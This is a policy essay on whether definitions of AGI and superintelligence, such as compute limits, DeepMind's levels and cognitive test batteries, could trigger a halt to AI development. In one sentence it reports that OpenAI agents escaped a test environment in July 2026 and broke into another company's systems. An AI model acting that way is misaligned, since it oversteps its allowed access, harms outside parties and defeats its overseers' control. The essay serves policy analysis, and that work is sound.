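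The agreement could also lead to unfair accusations. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more computation than its main limit allows, many of them ordinary commercial products. The agreement doesn't punish anyone for those, but a company that trained a similar model afterwards without permission would be presumed to be building something that could end humanity. Exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology reduce the problem for developers who apply in time.

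### What the limits then have to do

Once the presumption is in place, the parties can disagree about what superintelligence is and still agree on whether someone has broken the rules. The limits then have to be set correctly, because a developer could build something dangerous within limits that are too high, while limits that are too low would lead states to give up useful systems and accuse harmless developers.

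Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure where the limits belong. They describe many of their figures as guesses and write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They would rather limit a system's capabilities, but no one can predict these before training, so they limit computation instead. They also see a diplomatic advantage in numerical limits, which avoid disputes over the meaning of qualitative words. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons.

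The presumption depends on developers needing a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues call superintelligence "a moving target" and worry that researchers might devise a new approach that uses far fewer AI chips. A training run using such an approach could stay within every limit, so the presumption would not apply and the parties would have only Article I's general ban and a definition they cannot test. The agreement tries to close this gap by restricting research into better algorithms and limiting monitored training runs to approved techniques.

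The agreement also leaves a gap for better harnesses. It counts a process as training only if it changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it does not restrict research on methods such as prompting. A developer could therefore make a permitted model much more capable by improving its harness, and the change would not count toward any training limit. The size of this gap depends on how much a harness can add, and the large differences between harnesses on some 2026 benchmarks suggest that it isn't negligible.

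### Laws that attach duties to something else

American legislators have also kept their definitions of superintelligence out of the binding parts of their proposals, though their aims are less ambitious. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would impose duties on developers of "advanced" systems, which it defines by training computation. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy their systems without complying, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

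The bill treats superintelligence only as a subject for the department to study. Officials would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach it, and would prepare options, including nationalisation, in case it "seems likely to arise". No one would have to stop training if it did seem likely. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of its staff, welcomes the bill but points out that it would not by itself prevent superintelligence. The paper also notes that developers would have to disclose information only before deployment, so a company could first train a dangerous system and use it internally. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the bill as proposed in February 2026.

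Congress passed a provision on AGI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Section 1535 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025) creates a committee of senior defence officials to plan for AI systems, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the act defined AGI in the same terms as the Rounds bill. The omission does little harm here, since the committee's job is to analyse trends and report to Congress by the end of January 2027, but a law would need to define AGI precisely to penalise companies fairly.

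The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, does not call for a halt. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes its commitments as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. None of the commitments it lists takes effect at a particular level of ability, and they apply to companies developing frontier models generally. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page text is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

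An executive order of the same day may cause more confusion. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. Trump said the new name better reflected what the technology could do. If agencies use it for AI of every kind, the term will cover even spam filters, and any American law or treaty banning superintelligence in the ordinary sense would need to distinguish that meaning from the agencies' usage.

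### Is the term too vague to legislate?

Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy earlier in 2025, criticised the Statement on Superintelligence soon after it appeared. He argued that people could sign it comfortably only because it left out how a ban would work. He thought governments would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power to stop superintelligence everywhere, and that few of the signatories would have supported one. He also doubted that research could continue if a technology were prohibited until proven safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, endorsed the criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

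If opponents can describe a ban on superintelligence as a ban on AI, the term does little to separate superintelligence from other AI. Other critics question whether such a boundary exists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could say when AGI had arrived, and the Persuasion essay that answered Miotti denies that intelligence is one measurable quantity. If these critics are right, a better definition would not help, because there would be no single threshold to define.

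Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Ball that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander also defended statements of intent that lack a method of enforcement, because they let people discover how many others agree, and specific plans can follow. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

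The child labour comparison is more useful than Ball allowed, because legislators eventually chose an age and checked birth dates instead of testing each worker's maturity. Age stands in for something harder to measure, as a computation limit stands in for superintelligence in MIRI's drafts. The objection that "superintelligence" is vague therefore defeats a law that only forbids developers to build it, but has much less force against a law that uses the word to state its purpose and a number to define the obligation.

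Ball is right that the number is easier to choose for children. Twelve-year-olds are about as mature today as they were a generation ago, so an age limit keeps roughly the meaning legislators intended, whereas developers can get more ability from the same amount of computation as their methods improve. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, calls the resulting danger "governance misspecification", meaning that a law regulates a proxy that no longer matches its purpose. Its example is the American export controls of the 1990s, which set a threshold for "high-performance computers". Officials had to revise the threshold six times in a decade as chips became faster, and the controls still became less and less effective.

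A definition still matters under such a law, because courts may use it to interpret the rest. The same review warns that courts in many jurisdictions read undefined terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. A judge deciding whether an unforeseen training method "materially advances" toward superintelligence would need to know what superintelligence is, and a definition based on "most cognitive tasks" would give a different answer than one based on the ability to destroy humanity.

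The officials who revise the computation limits would also need to know how close models were to being able to destroy humanity. Miotti's treaty would have states meet at least once a year to review the limits. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Officials could test newly trained models to learn how much more ability developers were getting from the same computation, but not how close those models were to that danger. They would therefore have to guess at a safe margin and persuade two rival governments to accept it.

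## Can levels of AGI say when to stop?

Officials could more easily judge how close models are to a dangerous level of ability if progress were divided into stages. Google DeepMind researchers proposed such stages in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, November 2023), which classifies AI systems by how well they perform compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they can do. The scale runs from software with no AI to superintelligence, so a halt could in principle begin at one of its levels.

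### Six principles for defining AGI

Morris and colleagues at DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests of AGI and found problems with most of them. In the Turing test, a person judges from a written conversation whether the other party is a machine, and the result often reflects how easily people are fooled. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of mid-2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough when the answers are unreliable. Shane Legg, one of the group, had helped popularise the term AGI for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but that description doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

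From these cases they drew six principles for a good definition:

1. It should concern what a system can do, whatever the process, so a system need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. It should require both generality and performance.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not necessary.
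4. It should depend on what a system has shown it can do, even if nobody has put it to use.
5. Its tests should resemble real tasks that people value, although these are often harder to score than ordinary benchmarks.
6. It should describe a path with several levels instead of a single endpoint.

Counting a system's potential suits a halt, because a developer could not stay below the line by keeping a finished model for internal use.

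### How the levels work

Performance is how well a system does a given task. Above Level 1, testers would compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means people who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard, and is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
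|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (all 2023) |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
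| 4, Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, but it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed these models as "Emerging AGI".

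Autonomy has a separate scale, also numbered from 0 to 5, because the same system can work under close direction or alone. At 0, people do everything themselves. At 1, AI is a tool that automates minor parts of a task. At 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at 3, an equal collaborator. At 4, it leads as an expert while a person gives guidance, and at 5, it is an agent that acts on its own. More capable systems can handle more autonomy, but designers decide how much to grant, and they could build an AGI without letting it act alone. Because developers can change a system's autonomy after training it, a halt on training would have to rely mainly on the performance levels.

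### Where later models stand

The DeepMind group does not appear to have published a level for any model of 2025 or 2026. When they revised the paper in September 2025, they renamed Level 4 but left the 2023 models in the table. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) noted that systems of about 2024 still counted only as Emerging on this scale. Three of the original researchers also contributed to a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It describes the levels as a first step and proposes a battery of cognitive tests, with example profiles of three imaginary systems.

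Legg commented on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declared that the AGI era had begun with the model. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with the *Financial Times*, reports that Legg thought Astra fell short of OpenAI's own definition of AGI and repeated his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. It does not report him placing Astra on the DeepMind scale.

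The consultancy Forrester labelled Astra "competent AGI", which sounds like one of DeepMind's levels. In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), this is the first of four stages, which a system reaches by being effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. DeepMind's Competent AGI is far more demanding, because a system has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. If rivals agreed to halt at "competent AGI" without specifying whose definition, one could announce that the threshold had already been passed while another kept training.

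### OpenAI's definition and its ladder

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on performance and could use economic value as a measure. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that a system seems to need deployment before it can produce economic value. The charter also requires autonomy, which DeepMind treats separately, so a highly capable model that could work only when prompted might reach a high DeepMind level without being AGI under the charter.

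What counts as "economically valuable" could also change as AI spreads. If AI makes translation almost free, translation accounts for less of the economy's paid work, so excelling at it counts for less towards "most". The result would depend on whether testers valued tasks at prices from before or after AI arrived. They would also have to decide whether physical work counts. The charter does not exclude it, but the definition Legg applied to Astra, as 凤凰网 reports it, covers only cognitive labour.

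Morris and colleagues match the charter's definition to their Level 4, Exceptional AGI, and most other definitions, including Legg's, to Level 2. Two developers who promised to stop at "AGI" could therefore sincerely mean thresholds two levels apart.

OpenAI also has a five-stage ladder, which it shared with employees in July 2024 and Bloomberg then reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site citing Bloomberg, reasoners solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, agents can spend several days acting for a user, innovators can develop new ideas, and AI at the top stage does the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and thought it was close to the second.

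Goldman (2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*) asked in Fortune where AGI falls on OpenAI's scale, since none of its five stages has that name. This omission makes the scale harder to use as a trigger for a halt, and so do OpenAI's descriptions of the stages. They name kinds of work without stating how well or how often a system must do them, so an agent that finishes a three-day job one time in ten might or might not be at the third stage. Systems also need not reach the stages in order, because a program such as AlphaFold can aid invention without being able to hold a conversation.

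### Which level would start a halt?

Below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expect most harm to come from misuse and accidents. At Expert AGI they expect economic disruption and job losses, and they think fears of human extinction are most likely to become relevant at Exceptional AGI (Level 4) and superintelligence. On this account, a halt meant to prevent extinction would have to begin before Level 4, which makes the arrival of Expert AGI the obvious trigger. A halt meant to prevent sudden social change would have to begin earlier, because they think Competent AGI could cause it.

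These pairings are forecasts, and they have not matched events well. Morris and colleagues thought that fully autonomous agents would probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and they listed misalignment among the risks of that stage. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, when the DeepMind group had placed no general system above Level 1. Those agents might have been rated much higher if anyone had tested them properly. If not, systems can be dangerous in this way well below Expert AGI (Level 3), and a halt at that level would come too late.

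The steps between levels are also large. A system could improve a lot between the 50th and 90th percentiles without changing level, then rise two levels in one generation. Morris and colleagues warn that progress may be uneven and could speed up once a system can learn new skills.

Percentiles rank a system among people, so they don't measure how far it is ahead of the best of them. A system slightly better than everyone at most tasks and one vastly better would both be at Level 5. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is about how far a system is ahead of people, so its limits could not use these levels without adding new ones above Level 5.

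The comparison group may change too. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, instead of with adults who have the skill being tested. The median member of that sample can't write a computer program, so beating that person at programming means much less than beating the median programmer. A treaty that referred only to "the 50th percentile" would be much stricter under the new baseline, at least for specialist skills, because systems would reach the threshold sooner.

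### Who writes the task list?

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up general ability, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, such as metacognitive tasks, should be compulsory. They considered answering these questions too complex for one group and wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to take part.

An imaginary system tested on ten tasks illustrates the effect of these choices. Compared with adults skilled at each task, the system is above the 90th percentile in six: programming, mathematical proof, science questions, summarising, translation and drafting contracts. It is between the 50th and 90th percentiles in two, reading charts and working out what other people know. In the last two, learning an unfamiliar game and knowing when to ask for help, it is better than an unskilled person but below the median skilled adult. If "most" means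 more than half, the system has reached Expert AGI, because it is above the 90th percentile in six of the ten tasks.

A second committee then drops translation and contracts, reasoning that summarising already tests language, and adds two metacognitive tasks: spotting one's own mistakes and learning to use new software over a week. The system is below the median skilled adult at both. The same system now reaches the 90th percentile on four tasks and the 50th on six, so it is only a Competent AGI. The table shows its level under each list and three readings of "most".

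| Meaning of "most" | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the tasks | Level 3, Expert | Level 2, Competent |
| At least 80 per cent | Level 2, Competent | Level 1, Emerging |
| At least 90 per cent | Level 1, Emerging | Level 1, Emerging |

A halt set at Expert AGI would begin in only one of the six cases. Both lists are defensible, since Morris and colleagues require metacognitive tasks but do not specify how many. Their text also supports more than one cut-off. They write that a system passing "the majority" of the tests can be assumed to have the corresponding level, but they also expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. Under the strictest reading in the table, the imaginary system is at the same level as ChatGPT in 2023, although it outperforms nine out of ten professional programmers.

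According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale for treating generality as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. These degrees would describe the imaginary system better, but a rule for halting development would still have to specify which degree triggers the halt and which tasks count.

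A list of tasks would not stay fixed either. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They write that to show a system has not reached a level, it is enough to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. This rule is sensible for researchers who want to avoid premature claims, but under a halt it would give a laboratory that wanted to continue training a reason to search for tasks its model fails, and the laboratory could probably find some.

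There is also no agreed way to revise the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing AGI definitions, rates the levels highly for their treatment of generality and autonomy. But it finds that no institutional procedure governs changes to the levels or benchmarks, and that the choice of benchmarks, certification and future revisions remain tied to Google DeepMind. If the levels were used to trigger a halt, OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory would be letting a competitor decide when it had to stop.

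Some researchers have tried to put numbers on such levels. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system at its first agent level to use at least three tools and succeed at least 60 per cent of the time under slightly changed conditions. For higher levels, auditors would publish in advance a constant that sets how much capability a system must gain from the resources it uses. If rivals also fixed their list and cut-offs in advance, they could not adjust them to fit a result they had already seen, but they would still have to agree on why development should stop at those numbers.

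### What the levels were for

Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, much as the standard levels of driving automation help people discuss self-driving cars. They also said shared definitions would give policymakers clear criteria for regulation. They intended each level to come with its own tests, known risks and suitable ways for people to work with the AI. They suggested including tests matched to the safety levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which prescribes precautions as models become more dangerous, but they did not propose that developers halt at any level.

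None of the main proposals up to early December 2026 calls for a halt at a numbered level of DeepMind's or OpenAI's scale, though a less prominent one may. The Statement on Superintelligence, MIRI's treaty drafts and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill use their own definitions. OpenAI's proposal resembles a scale of levels in that it would require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but OpenAI has not tied those steps to either scale.

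A ban on superintelligence sounds like a halt at Level 5. Miotti's treaty also bans AGI, so it seems to call for an earlier halt. If "human-level" in the treaty refers to the median skilled adult, the ban would begin around Level 2. If it refers to an unskilled person, the treaty would have banned the chatbots of 2023.

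## Can a battery of cognitive tests say when to stop?

The DeepMind levels leave open which tasks count towards general intelligence. Psychologists had a similar problem with people, and over about a century developed batteries of tests, each aimed at particular mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill in them, and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI.

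The 33 contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, as well as Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the tests. A single score seems well suited to triggering a halt, since rivals could agree to stop at, say, 90 per cent.

### A theory of human abilities

The battery draws on Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed using factor analysis. This statistical method looks for underlying abilities that could explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. For instance, if people with large vocabularies also know many historical facts, a single ability may explain both.

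The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as processing speed and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span, the number of items a person can repeat after hearing them once. Nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

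*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues took McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived ten machine abilities from the rest. They test narrow abilities separately because a system might pass a general task by using one strength to make up for a weakness.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

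Each of the ten abilities is worth up to ten points.

| Ability | What testers look for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, inferring what others know | 0 | 7 |
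| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
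| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Testers award a few points for each smaller skill within an ability, often using a pass mark. A system earns the two points for arithmetic if it correctly answers more than 95 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, provided that it has not memorised them. It earns the four points for not inventing facts if it gives false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual quiz, without searching the internet.

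GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 in reasoning: 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction (working out a hidden rule), 2 out of 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for adapting when a rule changes without warning. Adding the scores for all ten abilities, in the order of the table, gives 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

GPT-5 missed 43 points, 22 of them in the three memory abilities. In a typical test of long-term storage, the tester tells the system about several made-up people, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then opens a new session and asks about one person's hobby. Neither model had any appreciable long-term storage ability.

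The group does not appear to have scored any model from 2026. In August 2026 the project's web page still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guesses in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 working as an agent would score higher, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent on every dimension. Adam Khoja, one of the battery's designers, expects most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). He gives a 50 per cent chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030.

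### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

The DeepMind framework, which Burnell and colleagues published on 16 March 2026, also has ten parts but doesn't combine them into a total score. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

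Testers first give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the people the system outperformed on each faculty and present the ten results as a profile. A system that scored below the median person in even one faculty would have a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with some real-world tasks.

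So far, the battery is a plan. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The day after the paper's date, Google launched a public competition on Kaggle to help create such tests.

The two schemes divide cognition differently. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, while the DeepMind group measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Under the first scheme, a developer might therefore gain a few points by running the same model on faster computers.

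### Do tests designed for people work on machines?

People who do well on a short test of abstract puzzles tend to do well on many other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other ability and use their puzzles to measure only reasoning, not overall intelligence.

This answers the objection, but it also weakens the case for using the score as a trigger. People who favour an overall-capability trigger want it to warn them of abilities that nobody has tested for. If a high score shows only that a system can do the tasks in the battery, it gives no such warning.

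Researchers could look for a general factor in machines as psychologists did in people, but the data are poor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected the scores of 39 models from seven organisations on 14 benchmarks. Older models had no scores on later benchmarks, and developers had often stopped reporting newer models' scores on old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks. Many of the models also came from the same few companies, so they were less independent than unrelated people would be.

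The same test can also measure different things in a person and a machine. Counting the letters in a word is a spelling exercise for a person, but a language model receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so it may fail even if it uses the word correctly. The battery also awards points for producing images and short videos, which a person could not do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people have no directly equivalent ability and use the task as a proxy for imagination.

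A score of 100 per cent also requires more than average ability. Testers present the induction puzzles in words and in pictures and score each form separately. A system gets no points for performing below the median person, one for reaching the median and two for reaching the 90th percentile, so an average adult would earn two of the four points. Some of the mathematics is at competition level. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, which is more than a college degree implies.

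They give no total for a sample of people, so nobody knows what a typical well-educated adult would score. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent therefore does not mean it is 57 per cent as capable as such a person. Burnell and colleagues similarly complain that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. Giving the battery to several hundred adults would largely solve this problem, and a treaty that relied on the score should require it.

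As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes, the definition also does not say whether a system can qualify if it performs well only when prompted. A system that never pursued a task on its own could apparently score 100 per cent. The paper nonetheless praises the battery's long-tested methods and precise comparison group.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Even with equal weights, the total score depends on how researchers divide the mind into abilities. McGrew's list of 16 abilities treated long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two. If they had combined them and weighted the nine resulting abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61 per cent instead of 57, with no change to the model.

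In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist. He imagines an AI that scores 90 per cent on speed and nothing on long-term storage. Its speed would add nine points to its total, but he doubts that a system should count as generally intelligent if it can't retain new information between sessions.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth and because they did not know which abilities matter most in AI. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, warn that the total can hide a crucial failure, and recommend publishing the whole profile. Other researchers have proposed totals that penalise uneven results. The parties to a halt would still have the difficult task of agreeing on either a single total or a rule for reading the profile.

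### Leaked questions and human graders

Many of the battery's pass marks are scores on public tests, including Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for university credit. A model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes inflate their scores by training on such material. They recommend rewording the questions or writing new ones, and they keep their two sets of induction puzzles private. Burnell and colleagues want questions to be private as a rule and independent auditors to check the tasks and the results.

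Their battery is also harder to train for in general, because it defines tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions. Anyone can write fresh examples of a task and judge whether a system can do it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different testers can therefore reach different totals, and they are content to let readers decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

That is fine for a research debate, but two rival companies would have a strong interest in disagreeing. If a halt began at 90 per cent, and one laboratory graded its model at 88 while a competitor graded the same model at 91, the definition would not settle which score was right. The parties would have to choose the questions and graders in advance and keep the questions secret from the developers.

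### When a tool stands in for memory

Developers can often work around a system's lack of long-term memory. They may give it a very long context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and feed it a project's whole history each time. The system may also use a search tool to find facts it can't recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a false impression of general ability. They say long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of material.

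To prevent such substitutes from earning points, testers turn off external tools in many of the tests and check long-term storage in a new session. For some products, however, it is unclear what counts as an external tool. A chatbot may save notes about a user and read them in later conversations, and all ten points for storage may depend on whether those notes count as a tool or as part of the system.

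Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that a model then becomes more "intelligent" when someone builds a better harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures its searching instead of its memory. They suggest deciding case by case which tools to allow, and giving the human participants the same ones.

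Hendrycks and colleagues have the better method for finding out what a model lacks, but a decision to halt development should depend more on what a system can accomplish than on whether its memory is "real". An agent that keeps good notes in a file could still pursue a harmful plan for weeks. A trigger should therefore use results from the strongest available system, with its tools switched on.

### Above an educated adult

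The scale ends at 100 per cent, and each ability has its own maximum score. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would get the same ten points. The battery therefore can't show how far a system exceeds human ability, which is the gap OpenAI wants to limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's terms. The DeepMind profiles are also limited by the people they compare systems with. Burnell and colleagues note that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so a system that scored at the top of the sample would need further study.

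A system might become dangerous without a high score, so the battery could miss the danger even if a halt should start well before superintelligence and the scale only has to work up to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create pandemic pathogens, carry out cyberattacks on infrastructure, or do all the work of AI research without people. Their battery has no test of programming, because they set out to measure general abilities rather than specialised, economically valuable skills. A system could improve enormously at writing software, which is used in both cyberattacks and much AI research, without gaining any points for it.

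### Stopping at 60, 90 or 100 per cent

A system's total score limits how weak it can be in any one ability. A system that scores 95 out of 100 has lost only five points, so it must have at least five out of ten in every ability. A system that scores 90 could have lost all ten points in a single ability.

| Halt at | Points above GPT-5 | Lowest possible score in one ability |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 3 | 0 out of 10 |
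| 90 per cent | 33 | 0 out of 10 |
| 95 per cent | 38 | 5 out of 10 |
| 100 per cent | 43 | 10 out of 10 |

If the threshold for a halt were 60 per cent, GPT-5 would have reached it just by learning to keep a musical beat, judge simple melodies and repeat nonsense words. Few people would think those skills made it too dangerous to improve. A threshold of 100 per cent would be too lenient, because a system that passed everything except the rhythm test would score 99 per cent and its developer could keep training more capable successors.

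A halt at 90 per cent seems more sensible, but a developer could avoid it by building a system that can't hear. The system would lose ten points for auditory processing, two for remembering sounds and one for a task that combines sounds with images, so it could never score more than 87, even if it excelled at mathematics, biology and deception. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on separate thresholds for the abilities they consider dangerous, but the trigger would then partly be a list of specific hazards.

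They would also have to allow for sudden jumps. OpenAI's models gained 30 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, roughly one a month. At that pace, a system would reach 95 in late 2028, close to Khoja's central forecast. But two results are too few to establish a trend, and scores may rise in large steps. If a laboratory solved long-term memory storage, its next model could jump from 85 to 95 with no release in between to warn its rivals.

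## What does "most domains" mean when abilities are uneven?

Two systems with the same total score on a set of tests can have very different abilities. One may do fairly well at everything, while the other beats the best specialists in some fields and loses to beginners in others. The second has a jagged profile. Anyone who wants to halt development when AI exceeds people "in most domains" needs an aggregation rule, which turns scores in many domains into a single verdict on whether AI has crossed that threshold. The more jagged a system's profile is, the more the verdict depends on the rule.

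### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with management consultants at BCG. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 of them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. They circulated the results in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published them in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026).

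*Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Business Data Solutions, 2026) reports that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of 18 creative tasks connected with launching a product than those without it. They also worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality. Other consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed for the AI to get wrong, because the answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 per cent for the two groups with GPT-4.

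GPT-4 is long out of date, and the researchers deliberately chose a task that was hard for the AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how much consulting work AI did badly. But skilled professionals did worse on that task with the AI than without it, which suggests they couldn't tell which tasks it was good at.

### High scores on tests, low scores on projects

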